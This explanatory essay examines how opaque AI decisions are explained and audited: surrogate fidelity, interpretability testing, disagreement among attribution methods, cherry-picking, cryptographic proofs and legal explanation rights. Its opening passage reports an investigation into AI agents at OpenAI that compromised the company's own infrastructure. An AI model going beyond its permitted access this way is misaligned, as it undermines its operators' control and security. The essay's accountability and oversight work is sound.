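OpenAI had the right to redact the published report. The investigators' private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to be published, so readers see the rest as paraphrases. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

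The agreed scope excluded several questions that an explanation would normally have to answer. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, or anything after 13 July, although the agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

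### Access for root-cause investigations

METR had already called for investigations that would cover most of these questions. As The Decoder describes the proposal, companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review inquiries into the worst ones. The researchers could run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also search the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggests retraining the model without parts of its training data to see how its behaviour changes. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

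Critics have focused on who sets the terms of these investigations. The Indian Express objects that OpenAI set the conditions of the inquiry and limited it to the week of the attack. The official period actually started on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. By October, METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* makes a similar complaint about the companies' control over what outsiders can see.

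In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can choose which employees some of these assessors speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions.

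## How can anyone tell whether a surrogate is right?

The bank's decision tree matches 94% of the old model's held-out decisions. That figure doesn't show which applicants make up the other 6%, how well the tree would match the old model on new kinds of applicants, or whether the old model used income, debt and other factors the same way the tree does. Investigators can test each of these, but several of the tests require that the target system still runs.

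### Tests of agreement

A surrogate can explain a model only to the extent that the two agree on held-out cases. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses surrogates based on observable features of texts to explain a language model that scores writing. Random forests reproduced between 81% and 95% of the variation in the scores, and small linear formulas did worse. The random forests leave the other 5% to 19% unexplained, so the paper presents its attributions as explaining only the part that the surrogate captured.

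Held-out cases cannot expose a coincidence present throughout the table, such as the overlap between low income and the six postal districts. An overall fidelity figure can also hide poor fidelity for one group, as it did for the self-employed applicants. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in data on incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants, using two kinds of opaque model and four explanation methods. They found that the average gap in fidelity between pairs of groups was as high as 7%, and that fidelity for the worst-served group was up to 21% below the overall figure. Rebalancing the groups when fitting the surrogates narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not close them.

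They also proved a result that should worry a regulator who uses a surrogate to look for discrimination. Let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be the shares of groups $a$ and $b$ that the target system refuses, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ the shares that the surrogate refuses. Let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be the surrogate's average error in each group, counting a wrong refusal as 1 and a wrong approval as −1. Since $g_a = f_a + r_a$, and likewise for $b$,

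$$(g_a - g_b) - (f_a - f_b) = r_a - r_b$$

Suppose the old model refused 14% of women and 8% of men, while the surrogate refuses 10% of women and 9% of men. The gap has shrunk from six percentage points to one, yet if men and women applied in equal numbers, the surrogate could still match 97.5% of the old model's decisions. A surrogate can also show the right gap while being wrong about many people in both groups, because its errors cancel out.

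Disagreements also tend to collect near the decision boundary, here the score of 0.20 that separates approval from refusal. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 held-out applicants scored between 0.18 and 0.22, and the tree disagrees with the model on 32 of them. Its fidelity is 60% for these people and 97% for everyone else. Counterfactual explanations depend on the surrogate's accuracy in this region. For example, the claim that two years in the job would have lowered the applicant's score to 0.19 is only as reliable as the surrogate is around 0.20.

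*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measures a surrogate's fidelity inside a circle around a case, then repeats the measurement with different radii. On an artificial data set of two half-moons, LIME did badly wherever the decision boundary near a case ran differently from the overall boundary. The paper suggests sampling altered cases near the boundary instead of only around the case. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends publishing the definition of the neighbourhood, the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit, and the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. A bank could do most of this from old records if it had kept the scores.

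Unfamiliar inputs are a harder test of a surrogate. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) trained small language models to balance brackets and complete code, then simplified their internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on new ones. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and sometimes only the simplified version did. In the second case, anyone who studied the simplified version would think the original followed a rule that it did not.

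The new inputs have to be chosen with a rival explanation in mind. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends changes that keep the proposed mechanism intact but break the competing shortcuts. For the bank, that means testing low earners from a seventh district. A thousand applicants from a different year would also be unfamiliar, but they would not help separate the two rules if the low earners among them still lived in the same six districts.

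### Changing the input on purpose

An investigator with query access can create cases that are missing from the records. One common check removes inputs one at a time. According to *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), removing the input that a correct explanation ranks highest should change the output most. But a correct explanation can fail this check when either of two inputs alone is enough for the decision. The altered cases may also be impossible, as with LIME and Kernel SHAP, and *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) warns of the same problem with interventions on language models.

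A surrogate can also be fitted to such changes from the start. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as a complaint and a politer version of it. The proxy learns to predict the target system's answer to both. In one version, the investigator adds a marker for "politer tone" to the original text, and the proxy predicts what the target would answer to the rewritten one. Agreement on these pairs is better evidence about causes than agreement on ordinary texts, but only for the concepts varied in the pairs, and only if the rewriting changed nothing else.

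### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis compared so many spots that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, argues that research on AI explanations has a similar problem and proposes a common framework for testing them. Anyone who offers an explanation has to state which questions it must answer and how much each one counts ($\mu$), which explanations are allowed ($\mathcal{E}$), and how to measure a wrong answer ($D$). The error of an explanation $e$ is then

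$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the system, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation. For the bank's tree, every question has the form "What did the old model decide about this applicant?", the allowed explanations are small trees, and a wrong answer costs 1. Someone who adds the question "What would it have decided if she had lived elsewhere?" has set a different task, and a different tree may win.

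The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or is the one lucky hit among many comparisons | A second sample of applications gives a tree with different questions |
| Misspecification | Even the best allowed explanation fits badly | No small tree can reproduce a risk that rises smoothly with age |
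| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | A rule about income and a rule about districts match every decision |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | The tree predicts refusals from income, and the bank announces that income caused them |

To show how easily such failures arise, the researchers took BERT, a language model from 2018, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether its internal values correlated with the sentiment of each sentence. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, which would probably have removed them. More troublingly, a probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal values, distinguished positive from negative sentences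 better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. This is probably because a random network's internal values still carry some information about the input words, and the probe learned from that.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised versions of the network and ask how often those do as well as the real one. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score of the explanation of the real network and $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$ are the scores for $B$ random ones, then

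$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test need not be expensive.

The researchers compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 random versions. Probes on the trained BERT detected sentiment better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's internal values. The representations of the place names, before any further processing, accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%, while the final layers of the trained model gave clearly better predictions than the random ones.

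A failed test means the probe has not shown that trained BERT does anything beyond relaying the words, though BERT may still use sentiment. Passing the test is also weak evidence, and the researchers call it a low bar.

The bank has no network to randomise, but it can shuffle the decisions among the applicants instead, which is another version of the test that the paper mentions. If the old model refused a tenth of them, a tree fitted to a shuffled table would score about 90% by approving nearly everybody. If none of 100 such trees reached 94%, $\hat{p}$ would be 1/101, and the bank could reject the idea that its tree had found nothing, although the income rule and the district rule would both pass this test.

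### When several explanations pass

Access to the internals doesn't automatically remove this ambiguity. In an example adapted from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network has two internal flags, A and B. Each turns on when income is low, and the network refuses if either is on. An investigator who switches off B finds every decision unchanged and concludes that A makes the decisions. A colleague who switches off A concludes the same about B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two accounts are equally simple.

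The investigator can settle this by forcing each flag up in turn. If she forces flag A up for a well-paid applicant, the network refuses the applicant. The account that mentions only B predicts an approval, so it fails. Forcing B up rules out the account that mentions only A, leaving the one that mentions both flags.

The paper uses this to separate two sources of non-identifiability. The bank's records are a case of underspecification, meaning that inputs and outputs alone don't determine which explanation is right. The usual response is to narrow the class of allowed explanations, for example to rules that use only lawful criteria. That produces a single answer, but only by assumption, and the bank would have to disclose the assumption. The network with two flags is a case of overdetermination, since it has two mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the output. The remedy there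 is to intervene more, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

Some researchers object that a network runs one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. Even if they are right, they need evidence that fits only that algorithm, so the problem remains.

### The disagreement problem

Investigators often run several explanation methods on the same decision, partly in the hope that agreement will show which explanation to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. They considered methods to conflict when they gave different inputs as the most important, ranked the inputs in a different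 order, or gave an input's effect opposite directions. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods rank four inputs to the applicant's score and mark an input with a plus sign if it raised her estimated risk. The first method's ranking is job tenure (+), card debt (+), income (+), age (−). The second's is job tenure (−), age (−), card debt (+), income (+). The first four measures in the table use the top three inputs, and the last two use all four.

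| Measure | What it counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top inputs that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same direction | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | 0.4 |
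| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order | 4/6 |

Researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a classifier of news texts, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches (rank correlation 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels showed almost no correlation (0.001).

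The researchers then showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time. To justify their choices, people cited the theory behind a method, how recent it was, their own intuition about the case, or the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Hardly any of these reasons are evidence about the network. The study's best-known figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve conflicts arbitrarily or don't know how to, is based on only 14 answers. Seven people described personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two said they would measure something like fidelity.

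Intuition is an especially poor way to judge a surrogate, since an explanation is most useful when a system does something unexpected. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), 80% of educators most trusted SHAP's explanation of the predictions for one course, and 82% most trusted LIME's for another. The study suggests they may have picked whichever explanation confirmed what they already believed about why students pass or fail.

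More recent work shows that many of these conflicts are not contradictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a gradient method and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. A conflict is informative only if both methods explain the same output, compare the case with the same baseline and alter the inputs in the same way. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the remaining differences to how methods fill in missing inputs and how they divide up the effects of input combinations. It also searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree. Investigators should therefore align the settings before examining any remaining disagreement.

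Some disagreement will remain if the investigator changes the model as well as the method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 data sets, between models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' attributions was below 0.5. Tree-based models mostly agreed with each other, but often disagreed with linear models. In one illustration, both kinds of model rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

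Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs and the background data, so two models with identical outputs everywhere would get identical attributions. The models in this study must therefore have differed in ways that the comparison of yes-or-no predictions didn't cover, either in their underlying scores or on the artificial cases that the method creates. Similarly, if the bank fits a tree and a linear formula to the same refusals, both may match the old model's decisions but produce different reasons for the applicant's refusal. Keeping the scores would narrow the range of possible reasons, but might not leave only one.

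*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the original model so that explanation methods agree about it more. This may make the model easier to work with, but two methods can agree because they share a mistaken assumption, so agreement alone doesn't make an explanation true.

### Whether to use surrogates at all

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects after-the-fact explanation for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If a surrogate always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. Any other surrogate misdescribes the original in some cases, and one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of them. She argues that because no one can be sure which explanations are wrong, no one can trust any of them or the system they describe. She concludes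 that high-stakes systems should themselves be readable.

The argument that a perfect surrogate could replace the model is sound for future decisions but helps less with past ones. The opaque model has already refused the applicant, and replacing it now won't explain why. The argument is also weaker against local surrogates. A linear formula might match the old model exactly for everyone who closely resembles the applicant but be useless for other customers. It would be accurate for her case, but the bank could not deploy it in place of the model.

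If a surrogate agrees with the original model 90% of the time, an investigator can at least check whether the two agree on the disputed case. But Rudin also argues that a surrogate can get the output right for the wrong reason. A model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history, and a surrogate might reproduce its predictions with a rule about race, which is correlated with both. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That description fits the bank's tree, but it seems too strict for the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from the diabetes model, since they confirmed that the original behaved as the tree suggested.

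Rudin's practical conclusion depends on readable models being accurate enough, and she has good evidence that they are when the data are tables of meaningful inputs. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, and when she worked on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. There are exceptions, such as the heart-disease network of the 1990s, which was more accurate than both decision trees that Craven and Shavlik compared with it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody may use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate. It is reasonable to require this proof from a bank that scores loan applicants. But no readable model can match an agent that reads letters and searches files, so the rule would allow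 the opaque system and people would still need an explanation of it.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends simple surrogates on different grounds. Scientists learn a great deal from toy models they know are unrealistic. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, uses two kinds of counters moving around a board to show how mild preferences about neighbours can divide a city. Páez argues that a short list of rules can likewise give a layperson a real grasp of how an opaque system works overall, even if it copies the system imperfectly. He measures understanding by what it enables people to do, such as draw conclusions about the system and use it sensibly. He also thinks that global surrogates deserve more attention because local methods are so unstable.

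Páez acknowledges that the analogy is incomplete. Toy and detailed models in science both describe something in the world, while a surrogate describes another model, which may have picked up only correlations. Another difference is that Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise, whereas the applicant is asking what actually happened to her. If understanding means drawing correct conclusions about the system, a simple rule that misleads her, as the income rule might, gives her no understanding. Páez's case is strongest for someone who wants a rough idea of which factors a system uses and when to be wary of it. Researchers can test how useful a surrogate is for that purpose by giving people the rules and asking them to predict the system's decisions.

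Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, accept the comparison with scientific models but warn that users need to know where a surrogate breaks down. Engineers can rely on Newton's physics because they know that it fails at very high speeds and very small scales. An expert who knows a surrogate's limits can likewise use it to answer "what if" questions or find faults, but a customer without that knowledge may be misled. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that people rarely want a model of the whole system. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two relevant causes, and want to be able to argue back.

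They therefore prefer counterfactual explanations computed on the system itself. For an applicant $x$, the program searches for the closest alternative $c$ that reaches a target score $T$:

$$\underset{c}{\arg\min}\; \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(c) - T\big)^2 + d(c, x)$$

The distance $d$ keeps the alternative close to her real circumstances, and the weight $\lambda$ grows until the system's own score for $c$ reaches the target. This method uses no surrogate, so there is no approximation to check. The answer can still be useless to her if it changes the wrong things, and she can't tell from a single alternative whether the bank's criteria were fair.

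This is good advice for a bank whose model still runs, but the bank in the example can only search for counterfactuals on its tree. It should then tell her how often the tree matched the old model, both for people like her and for cases close to the cut-off, which is the sort of information Mittelstadt and colleagues say a lay person needs. If income and postal district are correlated in its records, the bank should also tell her that it cannot say which of them the old model used.

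## Can an explanation be relied on when its author has a stake in the dispute?

The bank has to explain the refusal, but it may lose money if its explanation helps the applicant challenge the decision. It knows that a rule about income and a rule about postal districts both match its records, and that only the district rule would embarrass it. It could present the income rule without saying anything false about the records.

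Bordt and colleagues call such situations adversarial because the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests. In a cooperative situation, such as a company and doctors working together on a system to detect skin cancer, everyone gains from finding the system's faults. Bordt and colleagues think explanations of single decisions can be useful there but cannot be used to hold anyone to account in an adversarial dispute. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, so the bank can choose among many defensible explanations and has an incentive to choose one the applicant cannot contest. People who keep giving bad explanations lose others' trust, but a refused applicant may get one explanation and never deal with the bank again.

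### Four choices open to the bank

A bank defending a decision can choose which explanation method to use, and different methods can give different reasons. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then explained its prediction for one person with four methods. A version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, attributed the most to capital gains. A bank that chose counterfactuals would still have many explanations to pick from. On the German Credit data, which has 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.

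Each method also has parameters, such as LIME's kernel width. Bordt and colleagues rely mostly on other people's experiments on this point, but they note that counterfactuals also depend on how the program measures the distance between two applicants. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) adds that SHAP is sensitive to how the analyst represents the inputs, for example whether income is an exact figure or a band.

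The choice of model can change the explanation, because models with similar accuracy can draw the boundary between approval and refusal differently. On a set of diabetes records, a linear regression was right 71% of the time and a random forest 74%. They agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German Credit data, for a typical individual, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. On breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier properly and another on random labels. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

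More data may not help. Thackshanaramana argues that attributions from tree-based and linear models will keep differing, however large the data set, if the inputs interact. In a linear model, the Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

which is its weight times its distance from the average. The credit for debt therefore cannot depend on income, whereas in a tree it can.

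Finally, the bank chooses the reference data with which SHAP compares the applicant. Bordt and colleagues show in an artificial example with two groups of people that switching the reference data from one group to the whole population can move almost all the credit from one input to another. Similarly, the bank could make missed payments count against the applicant by comparing her with approved applicants, or in her favour by comparing her with other refused applicants.

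These experiments show that the choices can matter, but not how often they would change the outcome of a dispute. Most are illustrations using a single person, whom Bordt and colleagues picked from the first few test cases. One could also object that the four methods don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues reply that this is their point, since the bank decides which of those things to report.

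### Bad faith and honest choice

An explanation can favour the bank even if no one intended it to. One employee might run SHAP with the default settings, find that card debt ranks as the top factor and send that result to the applicant. Another might try ten settings and send the result that hides an awkward factor, and the applicant could receive the same letter in both cases.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, try to draw the line precisely. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under the provider's own criterion. In their example, a lender refuses a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Her file yields five counterfactuals, including these two:

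| Changed application | Inputs changed | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Male, €28,000, temporary job, age 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| Female, €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.03 |

The first of the five explanations, which reveals that sex may matter, is the best if the lender prefers the fewest changes, and the second is the best if it prefers the shortest distance. Both criteria are standard. A lender that chose distance years ago and reports the second explanation has followed its own rule, but one that looked at both explanations and then announced that it prefers distance has cherry-picked. An outside auditor sees the same explanation and stated criterion in both cases.

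Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picked counterfactual explanations are hard to detect, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure. The usual measures of a counterfactual's quality vary so much between reasonable settings that the variation often hides the effect of deliberate selection. Researchers have also shown that a surrogate can be made to hide discrimination by the system it imitates.

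*X Hacking* (2024) compares selecting a model for its convenient explanation with p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives the result they want. Neither practice requires dishonesty. An employee who gets an embarrassing attribution may sincerely suspect a mistake, change the settings and stop checking once the result looks sensible. The applicant will rarely be able to prove why the bank picked its explanation, so for her it matters more whether the bank could have picked it after seeing the alternatives.

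### Checking from outside

An examiner who can query the system can run her own analysis, with her own method and reference data, instead of accepting the bank's choices. Bordt and colleagues go further and say that she should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing how the system treats different groups.

Direct queries also settle some questions about single decisions. In the example from Hinns and colleagues, the examiner could change only the applicant's sex and see whether the refusal became an approval. The answer doesn't depend on a kernel width or a reference set. But if she wants to say how much each input contributed, she has to make those choices, as the bank does, and if the applicant is paying her, she has a stake too. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that access to the source code and training data would rule out manipulated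 explanations, but the examiner would still have no standard for which honest explanation was correct.

*XAudit* (2022) argues that explanations can help even an examiner with query access. In its experiments, they significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst-case results were much less encouraging. It leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future research, so the saving may disappear when the bank has a reason to mislead.

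Applicants who can't query the system might instead pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them against each other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that this can take an impractical number of cases. A local explanation can be checked only against other people in the region it covers. If that region holds a share $\lambda$ of all applicants, the number of cases needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. If it holds one applicant in 100,000, even the bank's full table of 60,000 would contain, on average, less than one other person to check.

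The regions can be far smaller than that. In an artificial example with $d$ inputs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that, for certain cases, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all cases. With forty inputs, that is about one case in four billion billion. Real loan applications may be less extreme than this example, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect some methods to remain checkable on tables with few inputs. Their analysis also doesn't cover Shapley values. Still, a consumer group collecting letters from refused applicants probably could not tell whether the explanations were made up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an independent party needs more access to the model.

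### Fixing the method first

Because detecting cherry-picking afterwards is so unreliable, Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead. Scientists guard against p-hacking in a similar way, by registering their analysis plan before they see the results. The bank could publish its method, parameters, reference data and random seed before any applicant complains. For counterfactuals, it would also need a rule for breaking ties, because many alternatives change the same number of inputs. How opposing parties might agree on such a procedure is a separate problem.

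A published procedure stops the bank from picking whichever explanation suits it after a dispute begins, but the bank can still choose a model and a method at the start that it expects to produce explanations favorable to it. Someone also has to check that the bank followed the procedure, which is difficult if the model is secret. The bank might decide applications with one model and explain the decisions with another, or replace the model after an audit.

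### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) address this in *ExpProof* with two tools from cryptography. To make a *commitment*, the bank publishes a short string computed from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the bank can't later present different weights that match it. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) calls these properties hiding and binding. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the bank convince someone that a statement about the committed weights is true without disclosing anything else about them.

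ExpProof uses both to prove that the bank computed a LIME explanation correctly:

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's general design is public. The settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
2. The applicant submits her application along with a random number of her own.
3. The bank's program combines the two numbers and uses the result to generate the altered copies of her application, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
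4. The committed model scores the application and the copies, and the program fits LIME's linear model to the scores.
5. The bank sends the applicant its decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out these steps with the committed weights and settings.
6. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment. If the bank cheated at any step, the proof will almost certainly fail.

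Proving every step of LIME's regression would be slow, so the bank proves only that its answer is close to the best possible one. Let $l(w)$ be the loss of the reported coefficients $w$, and $l(w^*)$ the lowest loss that any coefficients could achieve. A related calculation, the dual problem, produces a number $g$ that is never higher than $l(w^*)$. It follows that

$$l(w) - l(w^*) \le l(w) - g$$

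If the reported coefficients have a loss of 3.02 and $g$ is 3.00, no other coefficients can lower the loss by more than 0.02. The applicant's software can confirm this without repeating the search.

For small neural networks, the bank's side took at most about a minute and a half per explanation, and the applicant's check took about 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most about 13 kilobytes, smaller than most photographs. A variant that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision, and explains the model around that case, took longer:

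| | Standard LIME | Variant near the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Checking it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 kilobytes | 18.3 kilobytes |

A bank could feasibly do this for disputed decisions, but the networks tested had only two layers of 16 units, the random forests had five or six trees, and each explanation used 300 altered copies. Yadav and colleagues had to round the networks' weights, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. They ran the tests on a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, and larger models would presumably need more computation. *NanoZK* (2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs for the outputs of large language models, but a LIME explanation would need a proof covering hundreds of outputs.

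### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the bank used the agreed method, which may still tell the applicant very little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be all the models that would give this applicant the same output, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

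$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < \text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where Rad, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well a set of models can fit random noise.

They prove that counterfactuals fail this test if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP fails if it could be any decision tree. Suppose the bank proves that the applicant would have got the loan with two years in her job. If the model's score can change arbitrarily sharply, we can't infer anything from this about someone with two years and one month. The counterfactual becomes informative if the bank also guarantees that small changes in an input change the score only slightly, and SHAP becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

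This standard is demanding. A true counterfactual can be useful to the applicant even if it gives no information about anyone else, since she may be able to stay in her job for two years.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also gives no protection if the bank corrupted the model before committing to it. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers part of this gap for models that combine many small decision trees. It offers a way to prove that a committed model came from running a stated training procedure on a committed data set. An examiner would still have to ask where the data came from.

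ExpProof guarantees that the same model produced both the decision and the explanation, but only for decisions that go through the protocol. The bank could refuse people with a different system and run the model it committed to only when somebody asks for an explanation. To rule this out, the bank would have to attach a proof to every decision when it made the decision, or let an outsider inspect the system in operation. A commitment would have helped with the March 2025 refusal only if the bank had made it before the decision and kept the model's weights, which it would need to produce a proof.

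## Does an explanation from a surrogate satisfy the law?

A bank that proves it ran LIME correctly may still not have given the applicant the explanation the law requires. What it owes her depends on where she applied. The European Union, Britain and the United States all give refused borrowers a right to some account of the decision, but they define that right differently:

| Law | Who must explain | What they must explain |
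|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The logic of an automated decision |
| EU, AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to reach a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK, data protection law as amended in 2025 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The automated decision, so that the person can contest it |
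| US, Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit |

None of these laws mentions surrogates. Whether a surrogate's explanation can meet the legal duty depends mainly on how strictly a court or regulator requires the actual reasons for a decision, rather than reasons consistent with it.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person may ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful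 information about the logic involved".

The bank's automatic refusal of everyone above 0.20 falls under these rules. They would still apply if the bank had bought the score from an outside agency. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. It is less clear whether the rules apply when an employee seriously weighs the score against other evidence.

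The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" is in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided in February 2025, a month before the imagined refusal. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It said the rest was a trade secret.

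An expert appointed by a Vienna court said CK would need the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information.

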